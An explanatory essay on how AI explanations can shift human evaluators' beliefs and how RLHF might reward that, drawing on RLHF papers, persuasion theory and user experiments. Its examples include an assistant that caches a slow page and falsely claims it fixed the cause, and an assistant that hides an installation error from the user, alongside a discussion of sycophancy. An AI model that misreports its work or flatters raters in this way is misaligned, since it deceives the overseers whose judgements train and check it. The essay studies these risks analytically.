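# How AI-Generated Explanations Can Change What Evaluators Believe, and What That Does to Training on Human Feedback

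## How human judgement becomes reward, and where explanations enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI models on people's opinions of their outputs. People read a model's outputs and say which are better, a second model learns to predict those opinions, and developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and much of the helpful manner of language models (systems that write text in answer to a request) comes from it.

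The outputs that people judge often come with an explanation of why the answer is right or how the model reached it. People judge work partly by their beliefs about what causes what, and an explanation can change those beliefs. Training on human ratings could therefore reward a model for changing its judges' beliefs about how the world works, as well as for doing the task better.

### From rankings to a training signal

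*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and much later work follows it. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts (the requests that users type). OpenAI then trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. The result was a starting policy, where "policy" means the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

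Then came the ratings. For each prompt a contractor saw between four and nine responses and ranked them. Four responses yield six pairwise comparisons, and nine yield 36. On these comparisons, from about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI fitted a reward model: a language model altered so that it gives out a single number instead of text. The number has a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

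P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the contractors' actual choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model rather than contractors scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy limited how far the policy could exploit errors in the reward model.

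The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. But high agreement doesn't show that their judgements were accurate. If all 40 contractors shared a mistaken belief about what makes a program work, they would agree more often, and the reward model would learn the mistake more reliably.

Developers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the newest policy's outputs and fitting a new reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says production systems rarely stop after one pass. It also lists AI judges as a common source of preference data, cheaper than people but liable to pass on their own biases. The evaluator, meaning whoever's judgement becomes the training signal, can therefore be a model, although the evaluators discussed here are mostly people.

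RLHF is now only one part of this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks where a program can check the answer. Human preference matters most where no such check exists, and evaluators also have to rely on explanations for those tasks.

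### True value, rating and score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use a question-answering task to separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. A model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its pick.

- The true value is whether the pick is correct, by the standard of several people who had no time limit.
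- The human rating is the verdict of one reader who has three minutes.
- The reward model's score is a prediction of verdicts like that one.

Developers care about the true value, can afford a limited number of ratings, and train on the score.

The reward model's score can differ from the human rating, as when a policy produces text that the model overrates but any person would reject at a glance. Wen and colleagues regard this as the less harmful failure, because people can recognise the bad output and refuse it. When the human rating itself differs from the output's true value, that safeguard fails, because the person who would refuse the output is the one who misjudged it. A better reward model would only predict the mistaken ratings more accurately.

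According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the model, which shows how tests based on approval can miss a fault that approval helped to produce. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the clicks were probably only part of the cause. The case is also an imperfect example of changed beliefs, because flattery can win approval without changing what users believe about the world.

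### What the evaluator believes when rating

The policy writes the explanation as part of its response, and the evaluator reads it before rating the response. The reward model later scores the answer and explanation together as one piece of text, so training can exploit any effect that a style of explanation has on ratings.

Suppose an assistant has to speed up a web page that is slow because a database query takes eight seconds. The assistant sets the server to hand out a saved copy of the page, leaves the query unchanged, and writes, "I traced the delay to its source and removed it. The page now loads at once, which means the cause is gone." The evaluator reloads the page, sees it appear immediately, and gives a high rating, although visitors who need fresh data still wait eight seconds.

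Those two sentences can change beliefs about the output, about the AI and about the world.

"The delay is fixed" is a belief about the output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. An assistant installing software hits an error and sends the error message where the user will never see it. The user finds a clean log, assumes the installation worked, and prefers this run to one that visibly failed. In their account, people rate what they believe happened, which may differ from what did happen. Lang and colleagues leave out cases where the AI itself reports on the results of its actions, and an explanation is such a report.

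Evaluators may believe, for example, that an AI traces faults before acting, or that it solved an exam problem by reasoning, without the answer key. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) shows why such beliefs matter with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. An evaluator should prefer the cliff road if they think the car drives perfectly, but the inland road if they think it wobbles. The paper's study of driving videos found that what people had seen of the car beforehand shifted their choices.

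One example of a belief about the world is that a page that loads fast has no faults left. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates how such beliefs affect feedback. Two people who both want a robot to reach a treasure quickly compare the same two clips of it moving on a grid. In one clip, the robot goes left to the edge. A person who thinks the edge is a dead end prefers the other clip, while a person who thinks the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the leftward one. If the grid does not wrap round, and a learning system assumes that the second person knows this, it can wrongly conclude that the person wants the robot to reach the left edge for its own sake.

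A reward model like InstructGPT's is open to much the same confusion. It is trained to predict people's choices from a single score for each response, and it does not model the beliefs behind those choices separately.

### Why beliefs about the world spread to other ratings

The hidden error message affects the rating of one installation. A belief about an AI's skill affects the ratings of that AI's other outputs, but has little effect on the ratings of a different system. The rule that a fast page is a repaired page affects how the evaluator rates every later web page, regardless of who or what did the work. It raises the rating of every fix that only stores a copy, and it can lower the rating of a repair that fixes the query but leaves the page slightly slower on first load. The evaluator applies the rule to these later outputs even if they come with no explanation.

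People want explanations partly to build a better internal model for future decisions, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists among the purposes of explanation. Readers usually hope an explanation will teach them a general rule, but they can apply a false rule to new cases as easily as a true one.

Formal work on RLHF has mostly left this possibility out. Lang and colleagues, for instance, assume a stateless evaluator, whose way of judging doesn't change over time.

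### Persuasive, correct and faithful explanations

An explanation is persuasive if it convinces the reader, correct if what it states about the subject is true, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's answer. The research literature usually writes "plausible" for persuasive. These properties come apart easily:

- The web-page explanation is persuasive and incorrect. It sounds right, a reload seems to confirm it, and the slow query is still there.
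- A model that copies a result from an answer key and then writes out a valid proof has given a correct explanation that is not faithful. Every line of the proof is true, and none of them produced the answer.
- A model that reports choosing a diagnosis because of the patient's age, when age did drive the choice but has nothing to do with the illness, has given a faithful explanation that is medically incorrect.

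Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its persuasiveness, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Ratings are human judgements, so they reward persuasiveness directly and correctness only as far as the evaluator can check it.

An unfaithful explanation can bring ratings closer to an answer's true value, which complicates the case that developers should insist on faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) come close to making that case in *From Plausible to Actionable*, where they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words as its reasons when its answer is right, and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights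 have nothing to do with how the system decides, but readers who trust the nicer-looking ones will judge its answers more accurately. The arrangement probably wouldn't survive RLHF, though, because a policy that highlighted meaningful words every time would score higher.

### Good explanations change beliefs too

A changed belief is therefore not by itself evidence of a problem. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best-performing models corrected about a third of the mistakes other models made when predicting the explaining models' behaviour. Similarly, when an engineer explains how saved copies can hide a slow query, the evaluator's beliefs about fast pages change and their later ratings improve.

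Explanations are a concern when they change evaluators' beliefs in ways that raise ratings without raising true value. Detecting this requires comparing ratings with true value, because a record of what evaluators believed before and after reading would look much the same whether or not the problem had occurred. Honest explanations can also reduce a policy's reward. For example, the statement "This hides the delay but doesn't cure it" is correct and useful, but it is likely to lower the rating of the response that contains it.

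This requires only that some explanations score higher than others and that training makes high-scoring text more common. The model doesn't have to intend to mislead evaluators or have any notion of what they believe.

### The claims that need testing

For a policy to earn reward in this way, four things have to hold:

1. Explanations from AI systems change what evaluators believe about the world.
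2. Those changed beliefs change the ratings that evaluators give.
3. Training finds the explanations that have this effect and makes them more frequent.
4. The changed beliefs last long enough to affect later ratings.

An evaluator may believe a false causal explanation and still rate by checking the result. Ratings may also change because an explanation is long or confident, even if nobody's beliefs about causes change. Changes in causal beliefs and changes in ratings therefore each need their own evidence.

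*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies agreement with users' false beliefs, but its analysis covers any feature that a response either has or lacks. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. When β is small, a feature becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it.

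Suppose one response in ten contains a misleading causal story, and these responses always score one point higher than the rest. With β = 1, their share rises from 10% to about 23%, and with β = 2, to about 45%. If the starting policy never writes such stories, their share stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities. Real training also explores and updates in ways this formula leaves out, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the size of its effect.

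This would differ from ordinary persuasion only if the evaluator's new belief persisted. If the evaluator has forgotten the rule about fast pages by the next session, the explanation has only raised one response's rating. But if the evaluator still believes the rule, the error will also affect the next round of comparisons and any reward model that developers fit to them.

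## How a causal story can change beliefs without changing the facts

In the web-page example, the assistant claimed that a fast load meant the cause was gone. This gave the evaluator no new facts, only a false interpretation of what they could already see. Economists have a theory of this kind of persuasion, in which both sides have the same evidence and the speaker supplies only a way of interpreting it.

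### Stories that beat the listener's own

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) sets out the version that later experiments have tested. A listener wants to know something, such as whether a company will succeed. The listener has seen relevant data and has a default story about how those data arose. A story, which the paper calls a model, gives the probability of seeing the data for each way the world might be. A persuader cannot alter the data but can offer a different story.

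The listener then compares how well the two stories fit. The fit of a story m is

Fit(m) = Σ m(h | ω) × p(ω),

where h is the data, ω is one possible state of the world, p(ω) is the listener's prior belief in that state, and m(h | ω) is the probability of the data in that state according to the story. The sum runs over all possible states. The listener drops the default story d and adopts m if

Fit(m) ≥ Fit(d),

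and afterwards updates by Bayes' rule as if m were true.

A false story can fit the facts better than a true one. Suppose an investor is assessing an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts with no idea of the entrepreneur's chance of success and assumes, correctly, that it was the same for all five companies. The investor therefore estimates a 57% chance that a sixth company will succeed. A persuader then suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count. This story is false, but the five results have a probability of 8.3% under it, compared with 1.7% under the true story, so the investor adopts it and raises the estimate to 80%.

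The persuader had an advantage because they saw the results before deciding where to draw the line, and the theory assumes that listeners don't account for this. A language model has the same advantage when it writes an explanation after its answer.

### How far a belief can move

The fit requirement also limits what a persuader can achieve. Under Bayes' rule, the listener's new belief in state ω is m(h | ω) × p(ω) / Fit(m). The top of that fraction cannot exceed p(ω), because m(h | ω) is a probability. The bottom cannot fall below Fit(d), because the listener would then reject the story. Therefore

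new belief in ω ≤ p(ω) / Fit(d).

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also prove the converse. If a set of beliefs stays within this limit for every state, some story will produce it, provided the listener is willing to consider that story.

In the web page example, suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant's change cures the fault. Under the evaluator's default story, a page loads at once 45% of the time after a cure and 20% of the time without one. The fit of the default is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25, and after seeing the fast load, the evaluator is 36% confident of a cure.

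If the assistant claims that pages load at once after every cure and never otherwise, the fit is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. This is below the default's 0.25, so the evaluator rejects the story. If the assistant instead claims that uncured pages load at once 6.25% of the time, the fit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. This ties with the default, and in the theory the evaluator accepts a story that ties. The evaluator's belief in a cure then rises from 36% to 0.2 / 0.25 = 80% on the same single observation. This is the limit in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's proposition, which divides the prior of 0.2 by the default fit of 0.25. (The limit on the opposite belief is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, which has no effect because no probability can exceed 1.)

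This limit reflects a trade-off, because if a story makes the data unsurprising, the data give little reason to change one's mind. The best fit a story can have while leading to a given set of beliefs is one divided by the largest ratio of new belief to prior belief. Here the belief in a cure quadrupled, so no story that produces this change can have a fit above one quarter.

Listeners are therefore easiest to persuade when they cannot explain what they see. The evaluator's belief in a cure could rise only to 0.4 if the default fit were 0.5, but it could rise to certainty if the fit were 0.2 or less. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider listeners with no usable default, such as a patient looking at test results. These listeners will accept any story they are willing to consider. An evaluator judging work outside their field may be in a similar position.

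More evidence helps only if people agree on what it means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that enough unambiguous data will rule out any given false belief, but enough ambiguous data will let a persuader induce almost any belief that the unambiguous data have not ruled out. By that reasoning, a failed test narrows the range of beliefs an AI explanation can induce, but a long log that the evaluator half understands may widen it.

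### Choosing which variables to mention

Causal stories raise a further problem, because different causes can produce the same correlation. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, give the example of a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign for holiday sales that might have happened anyway. Advertising and sales do rise together, but the firm needs to know whether sales would fall if it stopped advertising. A causal graph represents beliefs about the effects of such interventions. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening to change X may change Y while everything else stays fixed.

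In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a speaker who cannot lie about data but can choose which variables to mention and which causal graph to draw between them. Once the speaker mentions a variable, the listener sees exactly how it is correlated with the others. A graph is consistent with the data if it correctly implies which variables are correlated and which correlations disappear when other variables are held fixed.

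The paper distinguishes naive listeners, who accept any graph that is consistent with the data, from sophisticated listeners, who accept that X causes Y only if X causes Y in every consistent graph of the variables mentioned so far.

Their main example is the link between an MBA degree and earnings. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that the degree does nothing for earnings and that the true graph has these arrows:

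- ability → education and ability → earnings
- social skills → education and social skills → earnings
- job tenure → earnings

In this world, people with MBAs earn more only because able and sociable people tend to both get the degree and earn well. A naive employee who hears of the correlation will believe a business school that says the degree raises pay, while a sophisticated employee will object that high earners may be more likely to enrol.

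The school can answer that objection by mentioning tenure. Tenure and education are unrelated across all employees, but they are related among employees with the same earnings, because someone who earns a lot after a short time in the job probably has other advantages, and people with those advantages more often have an MBA. If earnings caused education, tenure would raise education by raising earnings, and the two would be related across all employees. Of the graphs that contain only these three variables, the only one that fits is the one in which tenure and education both affect earnings.

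| Variables the employee knows about | Graphs consistent with the data |
|---|---|
| Education, earnings | Education → earnings, or earnings → education |
| Education, earnings, tenure | Only education → earnings ← tenure |
| The same and ability | Education → earnings remains, and ability → earnings joins it |
| The same, ability and social skills | No arrow between education and earnings |

So a careful employee comes to believe something false after hearing a single true fact about tenure. More generally, one extra variable is enough if it affects Y and is unrelated to X. When X really does cause Y, two independent causes of X are also enough if they affect Y only through X. Without such variables, persuading a sophisticated listener may take a great many variables or be impossible.

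The trick depends on the sophisticated listener never considering variables that nobody has mentioned. The true graph, which includes ability and social skills, produces exactly the same pattern between education, earnings and tenure. An employee who asked whether something unmentioned might cause both the degree and the pay would have no reason to accept the school's conclusion. Burkovskaya and Starkov acknowledge that their results depend on assuming that listeners don't ask this. They defend the assumption by arguing that hidden causes can explain any data, which leaves the listener with no clear way to choose among stories that use them.

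If Y causes X, no choice of variables will persuade sophisticated listeners that X causes Y. Burkovskaya and Starkov apply this to labour unions, which have long pointed to their members' higher wages. If high wages lead workers to unionise and unions do not raise wages, no selection of true data will convince a sophisticated worker that unions raise wages, but the correlation alone is enough to convince a naive one.

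Even a naive listener who already believes the true causal direction can be persuaded to abandon it. In the theory, a listener who finds one link in their causal graph refuted discards the whole graph and considers the speaker's replacement. A speaker can therefore correct a real but minor mistake and include a false link in the new graph, as long as the data do not rule that link out. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this persuasion by nitpicking, and note that listeners who discarded only the refuted link would be harder to deceive.

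### Why a false link is harder to remove

Suppose the employer now wants to convince the employee that the MBA has no effect on pay. The employer has to mention both ability and social skills. Among people of equal ability, those with MBAs still earn more because social skills differ, so an employee who hears only about ability sees no reason to drop the arrow from the MBA to pay. In general, the speaker must disclose enough variables to account for every source of the correlation, so if it comes from 20 separate common causes, the speaker must disclose all 20.

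Full disclosure is necessary but may not be sufficient. Suppose C causes both X and Y, and a listener believes that Y causes X. When the listener learns about C, they can treat it as a step from Y to X and still believe that Y affects X, though indirectly.

It is therefore often easier to replace a false link with its reverse than with the truth. In the MBA example, the employer could have got in first by describing a scholarship lottery. The lottery affects education and is unrelated to earnings, so this one variable would have persuaded the employee that high earnings lead people to take the degree. That is also false, but it serves the employer's purpose with one variable where the truth needs two. (Whoever speaks first has the advantage in this theory, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory tends to favour whoever speaks last.)

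The same asymmetry could affect people who rate AI outputs. Suppose that programs with long comments fail less often because careful programmers and generous deadlines produce both long comments and sound code. An assistant can use a single sentence to convince a naive reviewer that comments prevent failures. To undo this belief, an honest explanation would have to name care, deadlines and every other shared cause. It would be longer and harder to follow, and much less convincing if it left one out.

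### Advisers and investors

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory with participants recruited online. An adviser and an investor both saw a ten-year record of successes and failures at an invented company, which had changed its chief executive once. The adviser sent the investor a story made of three numbers: the year of the change, the yearly chance of success before it, and the yearly chance of success after it. The investor then estimated the yearly chance of success after the change. A more accurate estimate gave the investor a better chance of winning a £3.75 bonus.

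A third of the advisers did better if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

Barron and Fries ran two versions of their experiment, each with 360 people. Advisers knew the true numbers in the first version and had only the public record in the second. In both, investors' estimates moved in the direction that suited their advisers. The second result is more telling because investors knew that the adviser had no extra information, so the adviser could influence them only by interpreting a record that they could read for themselves.

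Advisers also shaped their stories to fit the record. Those who wanted a high estimate for the current chief executive gave the previous one a lower chance of success than other advisers did.

To test whether fit itself persuades, Barron and Fries had the second group of investors choose between a human adviser's story and one written by a computer. They varied how well the computer's story fitted the record while leaving its claim about the current chief executive unchanged. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's fitted well. This effect is much weaker than the theory predicts, which is that investors always choose the better-fitting story. In one round the computer's story was exactly true, and investors still chose the human's 49% of the time.

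In two more treatments, with 180 people in each, investors saw the adviser's estimate for the current chief executive either alone or with the rest of the story as its explanation. Adding the explanation made no difference on average, but it made the estimate more persuasive when the explanation fitted the record well and less persuasive when it fitted badly. If raters of AI outputs behave the same way, training would favour explanations that agree with what the rater can see, and merely attaching an explanation would not increase the reward.

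Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors: telling them what their adviser stood to gain, asking them to interpret the record before hearing the adviser, and hiding the record from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. Disclosure did help investors whose advisers were lying, but about 30% of the stories from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and suspicious investors may have discounted those too. In all three cases the adviser knew the true numbers. In *Narrative Persuasion 3* (2025), Barron and Fries registered a further experiment to test disclosure when advisers know no more than investors.

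These experiments changed estimates about one invented company at a time. They did not test whether investors inferred a general rule and applied it to the next company, as a lasting change in an evaluator's beliefs would require.

### When people check the story

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, found people much harder to mislead. They had 414 people in a Zurich laboratory choose repeatedly between two advisers, each with a different causal graph linking an investment, a payoff and two other variables. In 14 rounds, one graph was right and the other wrong. Participants could open up to 18 charts showing which variables were correlated, some with a third variable held fixed. Nobody told them how to connect the charts to the graphs. Their pay depended on how the investment recommended by their chosen adviser performed.

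In each of the 14 rounds, at least two thirds of participants chose the correct graph, and the average participant chose correctly in ten. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of participants could use all the relevant correlations to reject wrong graphs, though even they seem to have chosen at random in about one round in five. Another 24% could use some of the correlations, and about 17% made no consistent use of the data. Tripling the stakes did not change these results.

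Participants who couldn't tell which graph was right mostly chose cautiously or guessed. Very few chose the adviser who promised the most. An earlier version, *Choosing Between Causal Interpretations* (2024), listed people who follow attractive promises as one of three main types. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that they made up around 15% of participants in that experiment, and suspect that its design encouraged the behaviour by not showing what each choice would pay if the rival adviser were right.

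Participants in Zurich usually found the truth because the wrong graphs contradicted the data outright, either by implying a correlation that was absent or by ruling out one that was present. Barron and Fries's investors chose the truth only about half the time because ten years of a company's results are too few and too random to contradict most stories, and advisers saw the results before composing their stories. This fits Schwartzstein and Sunderam's prediction that false stories are most persuasive when the data are very random. An evaluator's ability to resist a false explanation probably depends less on intelligence than on whether the available evidence could contradict it.

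### A paid rater with a few minutes

The theories and experiments describe listeners who differ in several ways from someone rating AI outputs for pay.

Burkovskaya and Starkov's listeners know exactly how all the variables mentioned are correlated, and the sophisticated ones work through every possible graph. A rater with three minutes, like the readers in Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, sees one output and perhaps a few results, and is probably closer to the naive listener. Lack of time may not be the main reason, since Ambuehl and Thysen's participants spent a median of 50 seconds on each main round. But those participants had passed comprehension tests, sat in a laboratory for more than an hour and could open clean charts with one click. When Ambuehl and Thysen ran pilot versions on Prolific, a platform for short paid online tasks, more than 80% of participants did not open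 a single chart. Raters who are trained and have their work checked might do better, but a rater who never looks at the data cannot notice that a story contradicts them.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit on what a listener can be persuaded to believe depends on the listener already having a default story that explains the data reasonably well. An experienced programmer has one for a slow web page but may have none for a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Without a default story, the limit gives little protection.

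Other assumptions may overstate the danger, since raters might ignore the explanation or settle on something between its story and their own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold, but more weakly, when listeners average between stories or distrust biased speakers. They also find that one public message persuades a varied audience less easily than messages tailored to each listener. When a policy has no information about who will rate its answer, the answer is something like a public message, so a more varied group of raters could be harder to mislead.

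Both theories assume that speakers tell the truth about the data. But language models can report things that never happened, as the assistant did when it wrote that it had traced the delay to its source. The limits on how far interpretation alone can persuade do not apply when a rater believes an invented fact.

Finally, Burkovskaya and Starkov assume that listeners can observe but not experiment, which is why removing a false link takes so much disclosure in their theory. This is the easiest of the theory's assumptions for raters to escape when they can run the output. The evaluator of the web page could have changed one record in the database and reloaded the page. It would still have shown the old record, so the evaluator could have seen, without a list of common causes, that the assistant had only saved a copy.

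## Experiments in which AI explanations changed beliefs about the world

People wrote most of the stories in Barron and Fries's experiments. In three other studies, an AI system supplied the explanations, and researchers measured what people then believed about salaries, borrowers, flat prices or the news. The explanations came from a template or a formula in the first two studies and from a language model in the third. These studies test whether AI explanations change beliefs about the world. Because none of them trained a model on the participants' judgements, they don't show whether such training would lead a model to produce explanations that change beliefs.

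### The office plant and the pay rise

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led an AI system to a different result. A bank's system might refuse Tom a loan, with the explanation that it would have approved him if he had earned £30,000. People often use such statements to talk about causes, but most predictive AI systems learn only correlations. Sometimes the feature a system relies on is an effect of the thing it predicts. For example, expensive clothes may be a good sign of a high salary because well-paid people can afford them.

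Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations change what people think causes what. They asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend who wanted to earn more. The participants considered nine features of an employee, including an advanced degree, which plausibly raises pay; an office plant, which plausibly has nothing to do with pay; and renting a penthouse, which is more likely to be a result of high pay than a cause.

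The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also saw one templated sentence for each feature. For example, participants read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant. Tešić and Hahn made up the list of features for the experiment.

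Participants then gave answers from 0 to 100 to three questions about each feature:

- Would you expect employees with this feature to earn more?
- How confident are you in that answer?
- Would you recommend that Tom acquire this feature in the hope of raising his salary?

The first question is about prediction and the last is about causation. Someone who thinks penthouses are a sign of wealth should score them high on the first and low on the last, and participants tended to do so.

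Hearing the AI's prediction made people expect a stronger link between the features and pay (p = 0.03, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike). It did not clearly change what they recommended (p = 0.74). Adding the explanation left expectations about the same (p = 0.36) but made people more willing to recommend acting on the features (p < 0.001).

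If the explanation had only convinced people that office plants are a good sign of high pay, their expectations would have risen along with their recommendations. Expectations didn't clearly rise, so the explanation seems to have changed something other than how strongly people thought plants and pay were correlated. Most likely, it changed their causal belief about what would happen if Tom bought a plant.

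This reasoning has some gaps. With about 30 people in each group, a small rise in expectations could have gone undetected, although a second experiment with about 45 in each group found the same pattern. Some participants may also have recommended the plant because it would change the AI's prediction, forgetting that the question was about Tom's pay. The effect was also small, with differences between the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers in the first experiment.

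The explanations had no clear effect on recommendations about degrees or the choice between public and private employment, probably because people already believed that these affected pay. The change came from the other seven features, most of which have no obvious influence on pay. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in subjects that people know less well, since people would start with weaker views about what matters. Their experiments covered only salaries, so they did not test this prediction.

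### A warning about correlation

The second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the three conditions and gave about half the participants in each condition a warning. Those who also saw explanations read that AI systems learn correlations, that a feature correlated with high pay does not necessarily cause it, and that the system's explanations also describe those correlations. The warning appeared on its own page, and participants saw a reminder of it before they answered.

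Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the warning were less willing to recommend acting on the features (p = 0.01). Their answers were close to those of people who saw only the prediction, so the warning appears to have removed the explanation's effect.

The warning did not fully remove the explanation's effect. Detailed comparisons in Tešić and Hahn's appendix show that people who saw both the explanation and the warning were still more willing to recommend the features than people in either control group. In this experiment, unlike the first, seeing the prediction without an explanation also made people more willing to recommend the features, and the warning did not clearly change this effect. Learning that an AI system uses a feature may be enough to make people think the feature is worth having.

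Even so, the warning had a larger effect than Burkovskaya and Starkov's theory would suggest for one that disclosed none of the common causes behind the correlations. One likely reason is that participants had held the belief for only a few minutes and had no stake in it. A reminder that correlation is not causation might have much less effect on a belief that someone has relied on at work for months, or against an explanation that describes a plausible mechanism.

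*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) counts an answer as cautious if it acknowledges that the evidence cannot establish causation, names specific obstacles such as reverse causation or a missing control group, and proposes a further test. Tešić and Hahn's warning did only the first of these. The later paper examines what language models write, not what readers then believe, so it does not show whether adding the other two would help.

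### Borrowers who seemed too competitive

Tešić and Hahn's participants could still see the explanation when they answered. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) also measured what people did once they no longer had access to the AI.

In the first study, 607 people played an investment game online. An investor starts with 10 units of money and sees ten traits of a borrower, such as how patient, agreeable or competitive the borrower is. The investor can keep the money or hand it over, ending with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had made their decisions in an earlier study.

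Each participant made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI system's help, then ten more alone. Bauer and colleagues did not tell participants that the last ten borrowers were the same as the first ten. They also gave no feedback on results, so participants could not learn from experience which traits mattered.

In the middle stage, one group saw only whether the AI expected the borrower to repay. The other group also saw coloured bars showing how much each trait had raised or lowered the prediction. The bars came from LIME, a standard method that fits a simple formula to a system's behaviour in similar cases. Bauer and colleagues used the decisions in each stage to estimate how much weight people gave each trait.

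| Trait | Its role in the AI's predictions | Effect of explanations on its weight while visible | Effect after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong sign against repayment | +240% | +149% |
| Patience | Strong sign of repayment | +95% | +59% |
| Agreeableness | Almost none | −45% | No clear change |

The percentages for competitiveness and patience look large partly because people initially gave far more weight to agreeableness than to anything else. Across all the traits the study could compare, explanations changed the weights by an average of 74% while people could see the explanations and 62% afterwards. Predictions without explanations produced no significant lasting change.

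The new weights led people to make worse investment choices. At first, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. In the last stage, people who had seen only predictions did so 62.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who had also seen explanations.

Much of the damage involved the most competitive borrowers. Participants had been wary of them from the start, and the bars seemed to confirm their suspicion. In the last stage, people who had seen explanations invested with these borrowers 45% of the time, compared with 55% for people who had seen only predictions. But these borrowers repaid about as often as the others (77% against 80%).

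A roughly faithful explanation can leave people with a false belief about the world, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The bars in this study fairly summarised a system that was right about 69% of the time, compared with about 60% for unaided participants. The AI often predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, because the borrower's other traits outweighed competitiveness. People who saw explanations overruled 47% of those favourable predictions, while people without explanations overruled 21%. The people who saw explanations had turned one part of the system's calculation into a rule about borrowers, and they applied that rule more strictly than the system did.

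An investor only needs to know whether competitive people repay, not whether being competitive causes them to default. So this study is good evidence that explanations change people's beliefs about the world, but weaker evidence than Tešić and Hahn's that they change causal beliefs.

### Property experts and a city the AI did not cover

Bauer and colleagues included a group with no AI in their second study and asked participants directly about their beliefs. The 153 participants came from the German property industry and had an average of almost 14 years' experience. They estimated the asking price per square metre of flats that differed only in whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and whether the Green party's share of the local vote was low, average or high.

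Before and after the main task, the experts used sliders to set how many euros each attribute added to or subtracted from the price. In the main task, they priced eight flats. One group worked unaided, another saw an AI system's price, and a third saw that price and how much each attribute contributed to it. Those amounts came from SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs using a rule from game theory. Finally, everyone priced one flat in Chemnitz without help. Chemnitz is a mid-sized eastern German city with a very different housing market, and the AI had not been trained on prices there.

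| Average per square metre | No AI | Price only | Price and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief about an attribute | €166 | €165 | €299 |
| Chemnitz estimate, low Green vote | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Chemnitz estimate, high Green vote | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

Experts who saw only the AI's price changed their beliefs no more than experts who worked alone. Experts who also saw explanations changed theirs by about 80% more. Compared with the other groups, they moved roughly a quarter of the way from their old belief toward the value in the explanation. For example, an expert who thought a balcony added €200 and then saw explanations putting it at €600 would end up at about €300.

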